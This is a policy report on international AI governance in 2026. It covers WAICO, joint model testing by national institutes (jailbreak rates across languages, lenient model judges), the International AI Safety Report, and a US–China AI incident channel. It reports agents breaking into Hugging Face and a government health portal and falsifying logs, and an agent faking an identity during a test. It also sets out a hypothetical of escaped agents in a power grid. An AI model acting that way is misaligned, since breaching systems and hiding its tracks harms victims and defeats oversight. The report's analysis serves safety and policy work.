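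According to SESEC, WAICO aims for an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI. That wording fits China's complaint about American export controls, but it does not oblige anyone to sell chips, and the countries that restrict chip sales have not signed.

### Whose interests it serves

China presents WAICO as an answer to the exclusion of developing countries. The Economic Daily argues that they are badly under-represented in AI governance, which is fragmented and lags behind the technology. Guterres came close to endorsing this view at the conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." It also quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, as saying that WAICO could become a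 leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

The members' reasons for joining are more practical. Kazakhstan wants to learn from other countries and narrow its technological gap. Belarus expects to take part in joint projects and help shape the international agenda. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko hopes membership will help sell Russian AI abroad. An organization that brings suppliers and customers together could plausibly provide these benefits without making frontier models safer.

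Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as a means of Chinese influence. In the CEIAS collection, he argues that China is building parallel institutions to spread its idea of cyber sovereignty, under which each state governs its digital space without much regard for international human rights law. WAICO could serve this aim without replacing the UN or any other body. It could train officials, draft standards and build networks among governments, whose representatives would then carry Chinese approaches into more powerful institutions. Caster still considers China's leadership in AI governance more an ambition than a fact.

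China has several advantages inside WAICO because it proposed the organization, hosts the headquarters and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member. Influence over standards could also help Chinese companies, because a country that adopts a standard written around Chinese systems will find it easier to keep buying them. But the agreement does not seem to require members to adopt any standard. Brazil or Malaysia can accept training in Shanghai and still buy American cloud services.

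On the evidence available in August, Blablová thought WAICO mostly brought together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. She thinks it may be wrong to start by treating it mainly as a body for setting norms. She expects it to bring China more partners, support for its positions at the UN and openings for its AI products. Chinese norms might spread with those products rather than through official documents.

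Open-weight models complicate this commercial strategy because a company in Kenya can download one whether or not Kenya belongs to WAICO. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, adds in the same collection that developers who give away their weights cannot charge a lasting premium for them. Membership would become more valuable if China restricted downloads abroad but exempted members. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed such restrictions with developers, though not exceptions for WAICO members.

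### What the treaty supports

The parts of the agreement that governments have disclosed fit Blablová's reading best. Two of the three priorities concern skills, trade and technology, and the third is support for the UN. The agreement partly supports China's account because it gives developing countries seats in a new Council, but those seats give them no known power over the companies whose models worry them. Caster's fears about influence concern what China may do with the organization over many years, which the treaty neither requires nor prevents.

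WAICO's effect on security is likely to be small at first. Most members have no frontier developer to restrain, and the one that does is also the main provider of benefits. Nothing disclosed so far makes training or technology conditional on safe conduct, so the organization does not repeat the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for access to technology. Members that help each other use AI more widely may become more exposed to faulty systems unless they also learn to test what they adopt.

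Setting standards is WAICO's most promising way to do more. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO's members agreed on a demanding test and bought only models that passed it, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to make their models harder to jailbreak. The Council could start by creating a working group on testing or incident notification, which would not require a new treaty.

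Such work could also give WAICO weight at the UN. Russia's foreign ministry wants WAICO to treat the UN as the central forum for AI, according to Rambler. Magliveras asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules. The UN probably could not, since nearly forty governments would arrive with a text they had already accepted. He also imagines the UN's scientific panel drafting a legal instrument based on WAICO's work, but the panel's present mandate rules that out, because the panel may not tell governments what to do in its reports.

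## Joint testing by national AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have tested AI models together since 2024. Kenya is the only one of the nine that has also signed the WAICO agreement. The institutes wanted a common way to evaluate models. In their first exercise, three institutes gave the same model different scores on the same tests, which showed why a common method was needed.

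### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the European Union were among the signatories of a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute, a government body whose technical staff test models, and other countries followed. The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report.

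At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The institutes built on it by launching a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions.

Later summits put less emphasis on danger. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much attention to investment, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final statement. That month, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on how AI could help development.

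The network also changed its name in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare methods, run joint tests and write guidance for other testers, with Britain as coordinator in 2026. The network cannot approve or ban a model. Its narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since measuring models together does not commit members to regulate them.

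China signed the Bletchley declaration but is not a member of the network. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. China looks unlikely to be invited to join while the United States sees the network partly as a means of competing with it. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, American participation is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

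### One model, three scores

The network has published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one by November 2026. The institutes designed all three to improve their methods, not to decide whether a model was safe enough to use.

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported the scores from this pilot. The reading score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missing and extra words.

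| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from the testing software. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, but they set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final answer. After the experts reviewed one another's code and logs, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

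The gap in reading arose instead because the Americans asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two institutes gave it basic instructions. None of these choices was a mistake, so debugging could not remove the gap.

If governments had agreed that hospitals could buy only models scoring at least 80 on this reading test, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. The British and American institutes gave margins of error of less than half a point, but those cover only chance variation within one institute's procedure. A developer could take its model to the institute most likely to pass it, and other governments might suspect that institute of favouring its own country's companies. In tests of dangerous abilities, the problem is careless testing, because a model given poor instructions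 scores low and looks safe.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difficulty from the third exercise, in July 2025. The British, EU and Australian institutes gave two AI agents hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. In a set of 79 puzzles, one agent solved 45 on some attempts but not others. If an agent solves a puzzle one time in five, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A rule against models that "can" solve such a puzzle would have to specify the number of attempts, but an attacker can keep trying past that number.

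Some test settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Changing the agents' instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect on success, and allowing longer attempts hardly helped. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, so a common rule would have to specify the test as well as the pass mark.

The institutes have made some progress towards a shared procedure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance document, advises testers to score all models' answers the same way, record every setting, and refine their instructions on questions not used for the final result. It lets the instructions vary with the purpose of the test. That is sensible for research, but two institutes could follow the guidance and still disagree about whether a model had passed.

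### Safety in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to jailbreak the models. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language checked these classifications and overrode those they disagreed with.

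In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), people found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Some gaps were larger than average. In a separate test by Japan's institute, jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

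Both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. For one model, English trailed the best language by about 14 points. Results also varied between the two models, by up to 31 points within a single category of harm in Swahili.

Canada's reviewer marked many Telugu answers as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question, and one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Such a model could become more dangerous as its Telugu improves. Translation can also change what a test measures. A prompt about forging someone's handwriting became milder in Malay because the translator used the word for "copy".

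A smaller, more recent test suggests that the gap persists. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. Software did both the translating and the judging, so the exact rate is uncertain. The researchers also tested 25 requests about copyright but excluded them because the results reflected the model's ability in each language rather than its safety.

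### Agents and unreliable judges

The third exercise also tested how AI agents handle fraud and sensitive information. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could do damage by accident, for example by posting text that contained a password.

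One agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%. These rates are well below those for chatbots in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Overall, the agents were slightly safer in English than in the other languages, but this was true of only one of the two.

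In several tasks, the agents seemed to notice that the test was artificial. In one, an agent created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues cannot tell from such a case what the agent would have done with a real application form.

A small institute can't read thousands of answers, so testers would like to have a model judge them. In the second exercise, the judge model and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In another case, a model was asked about DNA-testing a named man's hair, and it explained what the test would need before mentioning any legal considerations.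 The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

A low overall rate of disagreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge accepted 19 of the 30 that people found unacceptable. It disagreed with people on fewer than 5% of the answers, yet missed nearly two thirds of the unsafe ones. In another set of 400, it missed 40 of 81. It did not reject any answer that people had found acceptable in either set, so only its rejections were useful.

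Judging agents was harder still. Seah and colleagues used two automated judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. French and English reviewers saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought they were specific enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to the models' answers and the rest to the reviewers. Most languages had few reviewers, and Telugu had one. In the second exercise, the Japanese reviewers could also see which model had written an answer and the judge's verdict on it, which may have influenced them. In the third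 exercise, the institutes put the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet.

### A report for governments without institutes

The International AI Safety Report summarises the research for every government, including those without an institute of their own. Its second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in India. Britain commissioned it and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute. Over 100 experts contributed under Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN scientific panel.

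Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries included China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over the text. Unlike the UN climate panel's summaries, the findings did not need line-by-line approval from governments.

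The International AI Safety Report's main advice on managing risk is to combine several safeguards, because each can fail. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the practices it highlights include working out in advance how a system could cause harm, testing for dangerous abilities, and reporting incidents. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten and fail independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if two of them rely on the same faulty test and always fail together, all three will miss one in a hundred. The joint testing exercises suggest that safeguards could share faults in this way, since a lenient judge could mislead everyone who uses it.

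These practices are for developers and regulators in any country, and the experts do not propose a treaty or international body to enforce them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts make no specific policy recommendations.

The report and the UN panel overlap in their leadership and in much of their evidence, but differ in mandate and membership. The governments invited to Bletchley gave the report its mandate, which covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The General Assembly gave the UN panel a broader mandate that also includes the economy, human rights and the opportunities of AI. Every UN member could vote on who sits on the panel, whereas most countries had no part in choosing the report's authors or advisers, so the panel has the better claim to speak to every government.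 The report has a narrower subject and more contributors, and does not need an Assembly vote, but it depends on Britain for its secretariat. Because Bengio leads both, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

### Whether the rest of the world has to trust the testers

A government without an institute has to rely on tests that others chose, ran and interpreted. Adan and colleagues argue that this problem exists even inside the network. They reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

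Kenya, the only African member, checked Swahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, for the third. But the records do not show Kenya running a model in any exercise, and Singapore's tools scored Kenya's tasks. Those tools worked worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools. Canada did not run a model either, so poverty cannot fully explain why some members didn't. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

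Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. They found that researchers who designed a test but relied on others for computing power or access to models never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test. Their proposal, which does not depend on this finding, is that every participant in a joint exercise should get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish.

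The argument for a small group is that some tests are dangerous to share. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon would help an attacker, and judging the model's answers takes rare expertise. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let the American and British institutes test its models before release, saying that such work needs national security expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). Developers also have to trust a tester with an unreleased product. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They plan to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

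But skill and trust did not protect Britain from losing access. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a report in the Telegraph. AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If Britain's access depends on decisions in Washington, even though its institute is one of the most experienced in the world, a small country outside the network can expect less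 access.

The argument from secrecy is convincing for biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, but it does not apply to most of what the network has tested so far. The joint exercises used mainly public questions and open-weight models, and the scarce skill was fluency in languages such as Telugu and Swahili, which many Indians and East Africans speak. Such work need not be expensive. Adan and colleagues describe a South African project on the language of social media that mainly used its universities' own hardware, and a Ugandan speech-recognition study that needed about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. A small group could keep the dangerous tests to itself while letting other countries design and run the rest.

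### What non-members can obtain

Countries outside the network can use nearly everything it publishes. The prompts from the language exercise are available online with Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software, and Britain offers a similar program called Inspect. The July 2026 guidance is meant for independent testers anywhere, but it covers only automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to defeat safeguards and the interpretation of results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

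Individual institutes have also published advice on testing. France's institute recommends that testers with little money first identify the decision a test should inform, and begin with a quick test. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods and results, but would withhold sensitive cyber data, details of successful jailbreaks, and test questions about weapons.

Tanzania, for example, which is outside the network, might want a Swahili chatbot for its health ministry. If the ministry chose an open-weight model, it could run the network's Swahili prompts on its own computers, add questions about local medicine, and have Swahili speakers check a sample of the automated verdicts. That sample should include plenty of answers that the automated judge accepted, because the judge tends to make mistakes on those. If the ministry preferred a closed model, it could send the same questions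 to the developer's public service, but only after release and for as long as the developer allowed it. The ministry would have to rely on what the developer or a foreign institute reported about the model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

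## The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The two countries build most frontier models but do not test them together, and testing before release misses some failures. Reporting incidents requires much less of governments than inspections or limits on training would, because each side keeps its models and chips and promises only to warn the other. Neither government has yet explained what counts as an incident or who would send the warnings.

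### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Diplomats and national security staff led the talks, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Each side described its policies, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. No second round of talks followed.

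The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue during trade consultations from 20 to 23 September and immediately held a first session, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began on 23 September and ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Each government published its own list of outcomes. The table compares their wording on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

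| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", President Trump's term for AI in general. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless while both sides mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble once lawyers define an incident. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability,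 and a definition using that meaning would exclude almost everything that has gone wrong with AI so far.

In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), foreign minister Wang Yi gave a slightly broader account than either list, saying the presidents had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The White House's passage on AI does not include this promise.

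In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

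Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

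It is unclear whether the two governments held their AI dialogue in November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, but no public account of one had appeared by early December. The session may have been held quietly or postponed. Either government could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's wording in September.

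The two presidents will probably next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of the year. The September lists include no AI business for Miami, only each leader's intention to attend the other's summit. The trade calendar may matter more. The AI dialogue belongs to the same negotiating mechanism as tariffs, and the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might too.

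### Agents that break in

Several accidents in 2026 illustrate what countries might report through such a channel. According to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government one.

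Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have more. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

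Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and enter a Chinese power company's network. The company's engineers see an intruder use a stolen password, explore the network and copy files, as a spy would. If hundreds of agents do this at once, it resembles an organized campaign. If they also falsify the logs, investigators will probably take that as a sign of guilt, since accidental intruders do not usually hide their activity. The traffic comes from rented American servers, which state hackers also use, and the laboratory may well have Pentagon contracts. Tracing the cause could take weeks, but the Chinese government has to decide within hours whether to disconnect the grid, raise its military alert or strike back.

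A phone call from Washington saying that its AI had caused an intrusion by accident would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government could make the same claim to excuse a deliberate attack. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 such intrusions are accidents and that the responsible government promptly admits 90 of them. The other 900 are attacks, and the attacker falsely claims an accident in 30% of them, or 270 cases. Only 90 of the 360 claims, or one in four, would then be true.

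Now suppose each message must come with the agent's instructions and activity records, and that attackers can fake these convincingly only 5% of the time. There would then be 90 true messages and 45 false ones, so two thirds would be true. Sending evidence therefore prevents misunderstandings much better than sending a quick assurance. But companies are especially reluctant to show these instructions and records to a foreign government.

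### From a company's alarm to a message abroad

Neither government has published a procedure. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, outlined for VOA what one would need, and the power company example can supply the remaining details.

The laboratory first has to notice that its agents have escaped. It can usually see what its models do on its own servers, although agents that falsify logs make this harder. If the agents run on a downloaded open-weight model, the developer can't see what they do, and the first warning has to come from the victim or the company renting out the servers.

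Next, the laboratory has to tell its government. Triolo thinks both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days for most reports and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's emergency office, so the federal government might not learn of an incident in time to warn anybody. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. But those rules apply to the operator of the damaged network, who may not know that an AI agent caused the damage.

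Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the example, Washington would send a warning under Triolo's trigger as soon as it learned that the agents were inside the power company's network, but under Chan's it might wait until the power failed. A low threshold would produce more messages and more embarrassment, but it fits the channel's purpose better because a government can mistake an intrusion for an attack before anyone is harmed.

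The message could be short. It would need to give the time of the escape, the addresses from which the agents operate, the systems they may have reached, and whether the laboratory has stopped them. It should also state what the sender does not yet know. The sender would not have to disclose model weights or training methods. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

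The Chinese staff would then confirm that they had received the message and compare the addresses with the power company's records. Both sides would also need codes or another way to prove who they are, since AI can now imitate an official's voice and writing. In the following days, the American side would correct its first account, answer questions and explain how the laboratory had fixed the problem. Without this follow-up, Beijing would have little reason to believe the next message.

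Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The procedure suits accidents best. It could also work for attacks by criminals, whom both governments want to stop, but no government would use it to report its own attack.

### Warnings about reactors and epidemics

States have notified each other of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for decades, and the rules they use exist largely because earlier warnings came late. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union, but when Swedish diplomats asked, the Soviet government initially denied knowing of any accident. It made a brief announcement that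 evening, nearly three days after the explosion. Countries downwind had lost time they could have used to warn people about contaminated milk and vegetables.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and both the United States and China are parties. The convention applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. The notifying state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then details such as the probable cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Every party names a contact point available around the clock. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and a voluntary system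 may be the most realistic model for military AI.

The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, handle the threshold differently. An outbreak's importance is often unclear at first, so officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
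4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources by asking the government concerned about them. The government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

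A similar test would suit AI because officials could apply it before they understood the cause of an incident. They might ask whether the damage is serious, whether the system acted outside its instructions, whether it has reached another country, and whether the victim could mistake it for an attack. The escaped agents in the power network would meet at least the last three conditions, so Washington would have to report them even if they had done no damage.

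Countries may report late even when the rules are clear. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice on the Wuhan health authorities' website about unexplained pneumonia, later identified as COVID-19. The office asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Countries also have reason to fear that reporting promptly could hurt them. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa. A country that quickly reported a runaway AI agent might see others ban its AI products.

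| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect another country's safety | Two of four criteria, or a listed disease | Not published |
| Deadline | At once | 24 hours after assessment | Not published |
| Who receives the warning | Affected countries and the IAEA | The WHO | The other government |
| Who else can ask questions | Affected countries | The WHO | Nobody named |
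| Penalty for silence | None | None | None announced |

Neither of the older systems penalizes a country for failing to report, so both depend partly on others being able to detect the problem. Radioactive dust sets off alarms in any country it reaches, and patients with a new disease turn up in foreign hospitals. AI agents also leave traces, but the victim may misread them and the agents may alter them. Governments that want honest reports about AI incidents will therefore need their own ways to detect them, so that rivals expect to be caught if they don't report one.

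### Human control of military AI

A message about an accident is most urgent when the victim's armed forces are about to respond, and they will have less time to read it if AI makes some of their decisions. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on a role for humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

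These are very different promises. Suppose a general orders an air campaign and lets drones choose their targets. The campaign satisfies the second version because a human ordered it, but it breaks the first every time a drone selects a target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations are major or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Czech site Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

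Even having an officer confirm each strike may give humans little control, because an officer who has to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each and will probably accept most of what the software proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless rules specify which decisions humans must make. He also thinks governments lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and should work them out in advance.

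According to VOA, no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi's remark about human control concerns AI in general and does not mention weapons. Bessent's description is therefore the main evidence for what the presidents agreed. He may well have reported it accurately, but officers have no written rule to follow, and a later Chinese government could deny having accepted the agreement.

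Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was firmer than the new understanding because both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The new understanding would extend the idea to conventional war. Qi classifies autonomous weapons as an area where countries race and confront each other, so a real agreement on them would be a considerable achievement.

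In a separate declaration in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article argues that three-way arms negotiations would be unfair to China while its arsenal is so much smaller. But talks on risk reduction could cover AI in nuclear command without negotiating the size of anyone's arsenal.

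The broadest effort on military AI is a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. None of its texts is legally binding. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States and China declined to sign.

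The A Coruña principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, testing, and training for their users. The United States and China, the two strongest military powers, declined to sign them but reportedly agreed in private on something similar nine months later. They may prefer dealing with each other to accepting a text written by 35 other countries. A private understanding is also easier to abandon, so it gives their armed forces less reason to change how they design weapons.

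### Whether anyone will answer

Much of the scepticism about the incident channel is about missing details. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. Without a definition, a government could always justify not reporting an event by saying it did not qualify as an incident.

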